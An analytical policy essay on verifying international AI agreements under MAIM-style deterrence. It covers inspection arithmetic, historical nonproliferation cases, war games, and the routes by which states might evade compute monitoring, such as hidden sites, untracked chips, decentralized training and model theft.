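Suppose the inspectors have the same overall accuracy across all 1,000 sites, wrongly flagging 19 of the 950 ordinary projects and missing 5 of the 50 forbidden ones, but all of these errors fall on sites where the indicator fired. Among those sites, they would flag 40 forbidden projects and 19 ordinary ones, so the probability that a flagged project is forbidden would be 68 percent instead of 91. The probability after a clean report would rise only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.8 percent. A second clean report would also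 be less informative if the inspections shared errors. It would cut the probability from 2.4 to about 0.25 percent if the errors were independent, but would leave it unchanged if the second inspection repeated the first one's errors.

Clean reports are more vulnerable to a host that prepares for the visit. If preparation cut the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent, the probability after a clean report would be 10.8 percent, and a government with an attack threshold of 10 percent would attack.

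Refusing an inspection is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Suppose 80 percent of forbidden projects turn inspectors away, and 30 percent of ordinary ones do so to protect their secrets. Of the 235 projects that set off the indicator, 36 forbidden and 57 ordinary ones would refuse, so a project that refused would have a 39 percent chance of being forbidden. A government that attacks whenever that chance is at least 10 percent would attack all 93, and most of its targets would be innocent. If inspections leaked so little that only 5 percent of ordinary projects refused, the chance would be 79 percent. Inspections that release only a compliance verdict would therefore help deterrence as well as protect secrets, because innocent states would accept them more readily and a refusal would be stronger evidence of a forbidden project.

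A forbidden project may finish while diplomats are still arranging an inspection. The next table gives the highest risk of this that is worth accepting. It assumes that an attack always works before the project finishes and never works afterward, and that the inspectors are as accurate as in the first example.

| L compared with C | Wait for inspectors if the chance that the project finishes first is below |
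|---|---|
| 10 times | 40% |
| 20 times | 13% |
| 50 times | Never worth waiting |

A government that fears a large loss would therefore wait only for a quick inspection. If both sides agree on access in advance, the government might not have to choose between attacking without an inspection and waiting too long for one.

### Arnold's criticism and the reply

Jason Ross Arnold raised several of these difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He accepts the aims of MAIM but doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough for it to work. In his example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They start their sabotage plans, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed detection,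 American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

Both errors can come from watching the wrong things. Arnold thinks MAIM focuses too much on compute, chips and data centers, and that new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. Its developers had built it with much less infrastructure than American companies used for their models. He wants governments to track talent and energy as well.

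More indicators help only if analysts weigh them together. If five independent indicators each flagged 20 percent of ordinary projects, 67 percent of those projects would trigger at least one. An agency that reacted to any single indicator would therefore suspect most of the ordinary projects it watched.

Arnold has another worry about speed. A government with alarming but unclear information can wait for more or attack at once, and it may decide that retaliation would hurt less than a rival's permanent dominance. Each side knows the other is reasoning this way, so each has a motive to strike first. This spiral could undermine even a good inspection, because a clean report on the rival's AI project reduces fear of that project but not fear that the rival has misjudged one's own.

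His third concern is espionage. Spying that tracks a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the watched state can't tell whether its rival wants reassurance or wants to copy its work. During the Cold War, botched spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress, and if its rival detects the lie, it will trust later honest statements less.

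Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the chance of conflict, but reply that any race for superintelligence would carry these dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They argue that MAIM makes the race safer by adding escalation ladders, talks about red lines, and verification that it would otherwise lack. They also argue that states will not rush to build verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one.

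*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes two claims, which helps sort out this exchange. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Normative MAIM is the claim that people should try to make that standoff stronger and more stable. The reply is persuasive about the descriptive claim, because if governments already fear each other's projects, criticizing MAIM will not prevent false alarms.

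It is weaker on the second. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify disrupting a rival's project, at home and abroad. This lowers C in the rule, which lowers the threshold for disrupting innocent projects as well as guilty ones. Verification would have to improve fast enough to compensate, but the measures that could do so are years from being ready, while the cyberattacks are already possible.

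### What formal models add

The strike rule treats the 5 percent as fixed, but a state's decision to start a forbidden project depends partly on whether it expects its rival to notice. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include this decision in their model of preventive war in *Known Unknowns* (2014). One state chooses whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and the other decides whether to attack, possibly without being able to see that choice.

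If a rival can fully see a state's investment in arms, the state does not invest, because it knows that doing so would bring an attack, and there is peace. If the investment is hard to see, the state may gamble on completing it before its rival can react. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that is not arming.

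The model's first result supports Hendrycks and Khoja on the value of transparency, and the last counts against making sabotage more effective while the evidence stays poor. In the model, inspections might also succeed by deterring violations, even without a dramatic discovery. If the prospect of detection cut the share of forbidden projects from 5 to 1 percent, a clean report after an alarm would leave a 0.5 percent probability of a violation, low enough to stop even the government with a 2 percent threshold from acting. But the probability that a flagged project was a real violation would fall from 91 to 67 percent, because fewer projects would be forbidden. Governments therefore have more reason to double-check a flag when deterrence works well.

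Information can also cause a different kind of harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level.

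Suppose two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each regards a victory by the other as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead in capability, because at any higher level the other team could drop all its precautions and overtake it. That lead averages a third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

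Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended this line of work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that a team has less reason to race if it learns its rival is far ahead or far behind, but may cut corners on safety if it learns its rival is close. The second effect is stronger only in decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. The race that MAIM's proponents describe, in which a short lead could turn into permanent dominance, would be highly decisive.

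These two models concern accidents and contain no attacks, so they do not show that inspections would cause war. They do matter for deciding what inspectors should reveal. A government can learn much more about how close the race is from a report that gives the size of a rival's training runs than from a statement that the rival kept below an agreed limit. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more favorable to openness. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed is itself the danger because it rewards cutting corners.

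Other models differ on whether rivals would hold back at all. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the contest even less stable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude instead that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state.

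Inspections would matter much more if Martin and Kelly are right that each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. The remaining obstacle would then be doubt about the rival, which evidence can remove. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, sabotage is the best move even with proof that the rival is behaving well.

### Kumchang-ri, Iraq and Iran

In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a reactor or a plutonium plant inside a mountain near Kumchang-ri. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access. The two governments agreed on access in March 1999, and an American team entered the site that May. It found a large, empty tunnel complex, which the State Department concluded was unsuitable for either facility. A second visit in 2000 found no change. The United States gave North Korea more food aid but denied that this was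 payment for access.

Several conditions favored the inspectors. A reactor needs a big hall, pipes and cooling water, so a team that walks through an empty tunnel can be fairly sure that there isn't one. The visit came about nine months after the first press reports of the suspicion, but the Americans could wait because a reactor takes years to build. They also had a strong reason not to attack, since North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a visit to a building that a rival suspects of being a secret data center. If the suspicion had concerned software, nine months would have given the host plenty of time to erase it. The visit also ruled out a reactor at only one site, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium elsewhere.

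Better evidence did not prevent war in Iraq. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later. Investigators who searched the country afterward found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

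The American government had discounted the inspectors in advance. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said their return would give no assurance that Iraq was complying. If a government starts out 90 percent sure of a violation and thinks inspectors would find it only half the time, it will still be 82 percent sure after a clean report. The American government also feared a growing danger and expected a quick victory, which meant a high L, a high s and a low C. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their model with this war, as a case of a powerful state attacking a weaker one on ambiguous evidence.

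Inspections provided information about Iran's nuclear program, but that information did not protect the country from attack. By mid-2025 the IAEA had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. On June 12 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, while inspectors were still in the country, and on June 22 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

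The dispute was about where the line lay. Inspectors could measure the uranium, but Israel was acting on its fear of how quickly Iran could turn it into a bomb. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defenses the previous October, which made an attack easier and more likely to succeed. In the rule, C fell and s rose, so the threshold for attacking dropped regardless of p. The strikes then made the evidence worse, because Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, the inspectors left, and the agency could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was.

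Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is discouraging for a state deciding whether to admit inspectors. If an AI developer opened its records, a rival might learn that the developer had advanced further than expected, and might attack sooner.

Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly since nobody measured L or C, so an analyst can pick values that fit. All three involve a great power or its ally facing a much weaker state. China could retaliate against the United States in ways that Iraq could not, which raises C on both sides and gives a clean inspection report a better chance of preventing an attack than it had in 2003.

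### War games

No rival powers have faced this decision over an AI project, so researchers have begun to simulate it. In RAND's game, Breakwater, competitors in the race to AGI might attack parts of each other's AI industry by cyber or military means. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's research questions, which are under what conditions a competitor would take preventive action, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND reports initial observations from early plays, along with hypotheses, so the game cannot yet supply probabilities for a strike rule.

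An earlier board game about the AI race adds a little evidence. Players usually form four teams, some of which represent governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." Players do not suffer the consequences of a real war, which probably makes them readier to attack. The finding still fits the rule, because a team that thinks it is losing has a high L and less to protect by waiting.

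Organizers of a game could test the effect of evidence directly by giving some groups an inspection report and others only satellite pictures, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many groups attack an innocent rival. The results would show whether players lower their estimates after a clean report as much as the arithmetic implies they should.

### Lowering the stakes instead

If the fear is great enough, no realistic inspection will bring p below the threshold. Some RAND researchers therefore want to raise the threshold. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized MAIM soon after its publication. They warned that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later proposed replacing the threat of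 sabotage with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

Mazarr starts from a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to turn into real advantages. No single moment would then let one state dominate the rest, so L would be smaller than MAIM assumes. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

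- the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and back the promise with transparency and visible restraint;
- the United States learns as much as it can about AI programs in China and elsewhere;
- it keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind;
- it hardens its infrastructure, disperses and conceals parts of its AI industry, and prepares society to keep working through an attack.

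Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the fear, because the two countries trust each other too little. He relies most on resilience, which lowers s in the rule by making an attack less likely to succeed and raises C by preserving the ability to retaliate.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes building resilience by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that can cope with whatever its rival builds loses less if the rival wins the race. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller criticizes the belief that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some AGI threshold. Frelinger says that expectations about the future create many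 opportunities for misunderstanding.

Both proposals depend on leaders accepting their assumptions about the danger. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, which would limit L. Mueller answers in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government might attack out of fear of a first strike that is technically impossible. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his assessment. More broadly, RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) describes seven typical strategies, including deterrence and a moratorium, that each rest on unresolved assumptions.

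The sharpest disagreement with MAIM concerns protected data centers. Mazarr thinks hardening and concealing them is stabilizing because it makes a first strike less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the same construction is reassuring or threatening.

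Concealment also makes inspections less informative. In the worked example, cutting L from 50 to 10 times C would raise the threshold for attacking from 2 to 10 percent, and the government would no longer attack after a clean report. But if dispersing and hiding sites lowered the inspectors' detection rate to 50 percent, as in the case of the prepared host, the government would still attack. Hardening a declared site while keeping it open to inspectors would avoid that loss of detection.

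## Whether the competition moves to what is not inspected

A state that wants to cross a threshold unnoticed may be able to move the work to places, chips or methods that inspectors don't examine. Inspections may still be worthwhile if this delays the state by years, but they will have achieved little if the delay is short.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into those that prevent violations at monitored sites, those that keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and those that search for existing undeclared chips. The proposals concentrate on monitored sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small data centers look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

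The next table compares how long several routes would take to match the example run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 chips complete in 90 days. The times exclude building a site or assembling a network.

| Route | Assumptions | Time to match the example run |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden site | 9,000 H100s at 35% utilization | 2.7 years |
| One hidden site that first waits a year for better algorithms | The same chips, with efficiency improving threefold a year | 1.9 years, including the wait |
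| Eight hidden sites working together | 72,000 H100s, and 1.5 times the compute because of slow links | 6 months |
| Volunteers on the internet | The largest active network in late 2025 | 9.5 years |
| Theft of the finished model | No training | As long as the theft takes |

### Hidden sites

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. Wildeford and Delaney think that underground sites or distributed computing might let a project develop in relative secrecy. Site size explains much of this disagreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment best distinguishes a data center from other buildings. So Hendrycks and colleagues are right about any project organized like those of today's frontier companies, but a state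 that expects inspections has a reason to organize its project differently.

A state could conceal a large site, but the MAIM proposal's estimate for underground construction suggests that doing so would be slow and expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Heat would rarely reveal such a site, except in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might, if the parties agreed to host them. The best chance of detection comes during construction, because few factories can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Like a design review, this surveillance loses much of its value once the chips are running.

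### Chips outside the scheme

Any hidden site needs chips that no register lists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the chips, but it was looking for the largest sites and relied on public sources, so an intelligence service could do better.

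Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic figure. It describes a proposed deal in which the United States and China would both send auditors to make sure that factories sell chips only to licensed customers. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips from customer records and the size of the largest sites.

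The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, more than four times what the eight hidden sites in the table would need. A single government could not necessarily use them, since many would belong to scattered owners and some would be too old or broken to matter. But a state that planned ahead could set aside 72,000 chips, about 0.4 percent of the world total, for around $2.3 billion at 2025 prices. Inspectors would have to find almost all the chips in that state's territory, which a good worldwide average would not guarantee.

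New chips are easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, and think even a simpler one would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. If an agreement tracked all new chips, governments would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Tracking all new chips depends on China admitting auditors to its chip plants. Without that access, Chinese-made chips would be the largest gap from an American point of view.

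Ordinary graphics cards and older chips are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, and a register that included every gaming computer would be unworkable. An evader using these chips would make slower progress, because the chips run slower and have less memory.

### How long a secret project could last

The AI Futures Project's 98.5 percent is the share of chips that governments could find. How long a project using the remaining chips could stay hidden depends largely on its staff. Suppose 50 people know the purpose of the single hidden site in the table, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so is 39 percent in the first year and 74 percent over the 2.7 years the run would take. If the eight-site project needed 500 people, the chance of exposure would be 92 percent over its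 six months. In that case, using more chips would finish the run sooner but would not make the project less likely to be discovered.

These probabilities are illustrative, and loyalty is hard to predict. Baker and colleagues note that the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A state could choose staff whose families it can threaten, and staff who stay silent encourage others to do the same.

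Two past weapons programs stayed hidden for much longer than any of the hidden-site runs in the table would take. American officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building a secret reactor in 2001, about six years before Israel destroyed it. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program for some fifteen years after signing the treaty that banned it before a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Western governments had suspicions before then but no insider's account.

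### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run across sites makes each site smaller and harder to notice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company linking its own distant clusters and a community training a model over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Satellite images would show all of these sites. But a threshold written for a single cluster would miss a run that stayed below the limit at each site, so an agreement would have to treat linked sites as one.

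Training across small sites on ordinary connections is harder because chips normally exchange updates to the model after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years. Engineers avoid most of this delay by letting each site train alone for many steps before combining the results, and by sending only the most important changes in compressed form.

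The method needs extra compute because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, a run across eight sites would need 1.5 times as much compute to match a run at one site. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives about six times as much, though nobody has tested the method at that scale.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest collaborative run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time and then shared updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly 1/570 of the example run and roughly half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

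The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that about 20 participants were involved and that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. This is good evidence that the method works, and that in early 2026 its results were two or three years behind the frontier.

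Developers have trained larger models this way, but only briefly. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers, at about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center. The developers stopped the run because of its cost after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At that pace, the model would have needed about five and a half years to process as much data as Covenant-72B was trained on. 0G, a company with a competing system, says its framework scaled to 107 billion parameters in 2025. All these accounts come from developers with a commercial interest in the results, and which model is largest depends on whether one counts parameters or compute.

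Orion-100B is more useful as an example of what a register could miss. Its 48 chips together were about as fast as 15 H100s, so the whole network would have fallen below the 16-H100 threshold at which the MIRI draft requires registration. Each Covenant participant had chips worth about 18 H100s and would have been just above the threshold.

Epoch AI doubts that such networks will reach the frontier this decade. It reported in December 2025 that their largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. But Epoch AI expects the amount of hardware volunteers will contribute to limit growth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days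 at its peak. A network with as much invested in hardware as Bitcoin could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but would need about $30 billion of equipment.

A government with a secret project would have little use for volunteers, because they would have to know how to join. It would more likely adapt the same methods to its own small sites. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several sites of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Limits on how much data can leave each group of chips would still work at declared sites. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would depend on chip tracking and on leaks, which would be more likely because more people would have to keep the secret.

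### Better algorithms

Research that makes training more efficient is the route hardware inspectors are least able to see, because it needs experts and some chips for experiments but no unusual building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that sabotaging data centers cannot stop this kind of progress, so deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it permanently.

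Efficiency gains also make a fixed compute threshold less protective. Suppose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP marks a dangerous level of ability today. If the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will be about 2.8 × 10^24. To stop the same ability, the threshold would have to fall just as fast.

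| Years from now | Threshold at 3x a year | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Threshold at 6x a year | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 9,000 | 10^26 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 250 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 330 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 42 |

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval implies an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so a sixfold gain would be slightly above their range. But they measured how well models predict text, which leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and better use of inference. Past progress also relied on growing compute for experiments, so an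 agreement that limited compute might slow future progress, while automated research might speed it up.

A falling threshold would burden ordinary users. After two years at the threefold rate, it would be close to the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which already covers widely used commercial models. After three years at the sixfold rate, it would be below the compute of Covenant-72B. Forty-two H100s cost about $1.3 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. They could probably accept having to file a notice when they crossed the threshold. If they faced network taps, foreign inspectors or a risk of sabotage, many would give up harmless work, and inspectors would have to cover far more sites.

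How far the threshold must fall depends on its purpose. If governments mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, an ability matters less once everyone can get it cheaply, and the threshold can stay near the frontier. If they fear losing control of an AI, or its use by terrorists, an ability is no less dangerous when others have it too, and the threshold must fall as algorithms improve.

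The other response is to restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose in the MIRI draft. Its interviews and whistleblower protections are the measures most likely to catch violations. But a ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on machines, and it would extend to universities. Two governments that want to keep competing below a threshold seem unlikely to agree to it.

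### Inference and reinforcement learning

A developer can also improve a model without a large conventional training run. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task through inference, which scattered machines can do because they need to exchange little data. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, then the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run, in which more than 800 nodes generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. The network used four times as much compute for this inference as for updating the model.

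INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, which saved the cost of pretraining. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a similar case, in which the company took an existing 36-billion-parameter model and did all further training over the open internet. The company says the result nearly matches, and sometimes exceeds, its own earlier model of twice the size. A secret project could also start from the best model that anyone can download, but it would be limited by the gap between open models and the frontier and by its supply of chips.

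A threshold that counts only the FLOP of the main training run would miss this work. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged that agreements might later need to cover inference and training after the main run. An agreement could require declared sites to account for all their chip-hours, whatever the chips were doing, and recompute samples of inference. For undeclared sites, the agreement would again limit chips.

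Moving work into inference can also leave a large, visible reserve of compute. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that such compute is "dry tinder." Under a deal that lets data centers keep growing but forbids dangerous research on them, both sides could quickly redirect the chips if the deal collapsed. The post suggests limiting compute more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce.

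### Stealing the finished model

A state could steal a frontier model instead of training one, which would leave no training run for inspectors to find. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and the copy would immediately start to become outdated unless the thief could continue the research or steal a newer model.

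Evidence about China's intentions comes mostly from American testimony. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that Beijing seems to treat cyber operations as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with buying data from commercial vendors. The same month, a House committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." Neither the testimony nor the hearing's title is evidence that anyone has taken a frontier model.

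Inspecting the thief's data centers would do little against this route. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep a model's parameters from leaving a data center, and close monitoring of the place where the model runs. The victim would have to do most of this itself. Inspectors' network taps could even give the thief another way in.

Theft may even make deterrence more stable. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, an apparent co-author of the MAIM proposal says that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. A government that can copy its rival's model has less need to attack the data center. But theft eases only the fear of being dominated. If the model itself is dangerous, theft gives it to a second state, which may have weaker safeguards and no inspectors who know the model is there.

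### Crowding just under the line

Some projects would stay visible to inspectors and change only as much as the rules required. Any declared threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, since a run at 95 percent of the limit brings nearly all the benefit with none of the penalty. For example, after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections that fell within the limits. The United States tightened the rules a year later. Similarly, after the Washington Treaty of 1922 capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, naval powers built many of almost exactly that size.

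Crowding near the limit makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a rival's estimates of compute have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 20 percent. If a run uses half the permitted compute, the rival will almost never mistake it for a violation, but if it uses 95 percent, the estimate will exceed the limit about 40 percent of the time. With a typical error of 2 percent, it would do so only 0.4 percent of the time. The closer states move to the limit, the more accurate verification has to be, and satellite images and power readings alone would not be accurate enough.

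Crowding just below a threshold also gives other states less warning. A state in that position can cross the threshold in days by letting a run continue, and several permitted runs can build on one another. An agreement could reduce this problem by counting all the compute that went into a model, including any earlier model it started from. It could also set a lower line, perhaps a third of the limit, at which a state has to give notice and admit inspectors. States would then crowd under the lower line too, but a mistake there would lead only to an inspection.

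### Hardening and the attacks that remain

States can also respond to the threat of sabotage by making sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect well-funded, state-backed projects to raise their security, using many AI systems to find and fix software flaws. They also note that few cyberattacks have had very severe effects, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival could threaten only ballistic attacks, a situation they call dangerously unstable. In their example, a state has begun hiding its AI work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced system yet. To keep its threat credible, the rival considers firing missiles at the building, at the risk of nuclear war.

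In the earlier example of the strike rule, a rival's suspicion had to pass 2 percent to justify a covert cyberattack and 10 percent to justify a missile strike. If a project is hardened against cyberattacks, a rival whose suspicion lies between those figures will hold back, so there will be fewer mistaken attacks. Above 10 percent, the rival will attack with missiles instead. The alarm in the example raised suspicion to 19 percent, and a clean inspection lowered it to 2.4 percent. Hardening would therefore reduce the danger when combined with inspections and increase it when combined with secrecy.

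Full hardening would also take a long time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might protect a national AI project, warns that parts from existing supply chains could carry Chinese backdoors. It expects moving those supply chains to the United States to take years, and most chip manufacturing and packaging takes place in Taiwan. During those years, a rival that saw the work begin might decide it was running out of time to stop the project.

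The apparent MAIM co-author replies that states preferring stability could agree to keep their compute centralized and unhardened even after technology made other arrangements possible. If states trusted the agreement, projects would stay easy to check and covert sabotage would remain possible. But each government would have to leave its most valuable machines exposed to its main rival under an agreement that either could abandon.

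### When displacement is a gain

A defender of inspections can reply that the hidden routes are mostly slower. If the example run takes 90 days in the open and 2.7 years at one hidden site, an agreement that leads a violator to hide the run delays it by more than two years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that deterrence can last, still think a temporary slowdown could give researchers and governments time to develop better safeguards.

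The argument holds as long as the violator cannot hide enough chips. With 9,000 hidden chips it is years behind, but with 72,000 it loses only about three months compared with the open run. So the delay depends less on inspecting declared sites, which most proposals emphasize, than on tracking chips. Even a modest hidden stock becomes a more serious problem as algorithms improve.

The outcome also depends on what the agreement freezes. Suppose a secret project has 1 percent of the compute of the largest declared project. If the agreement holds declared models at their present ability, a secret project that keeps up with better algorithms will match them in about 4.2 years at the threefold rate or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, and then lead. If the agreement limits compute and lets everyone use better algorithms, the declared project keeps its hundredfold advantage in compute. The secret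 project would still reach today's level of ability in the same 4.2 or 2.6 years, which matters to governments that fear the technology itself, but it would not threaten to dominate anyone.

A slow route must also be slow enough for the other side to notice and respond. A covert project lasting several years gives whistleblowers and spies more opportunities than a 90-day run does. This advantage is smaller if the rival relaxes because inspectors keep reporting that the declared sites are clean. Intelligence agencies would have to keep looking, and a government would have to remember that a clean report covers only the places inspectors visited.

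How tempted a state is to hide AI work depends on how much it wants to cross the threshold. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study that also found no support for the view that China is racing toward it. If that is correct, China currently has little reason to fund a hidden project. Its view could change if the United States appeared close to a recursion. China could then keep a project secret more easily than the United States, where companies face a free press and employees often change jobs. American negotiators would probably discount any delay that applied mainly to their own side.
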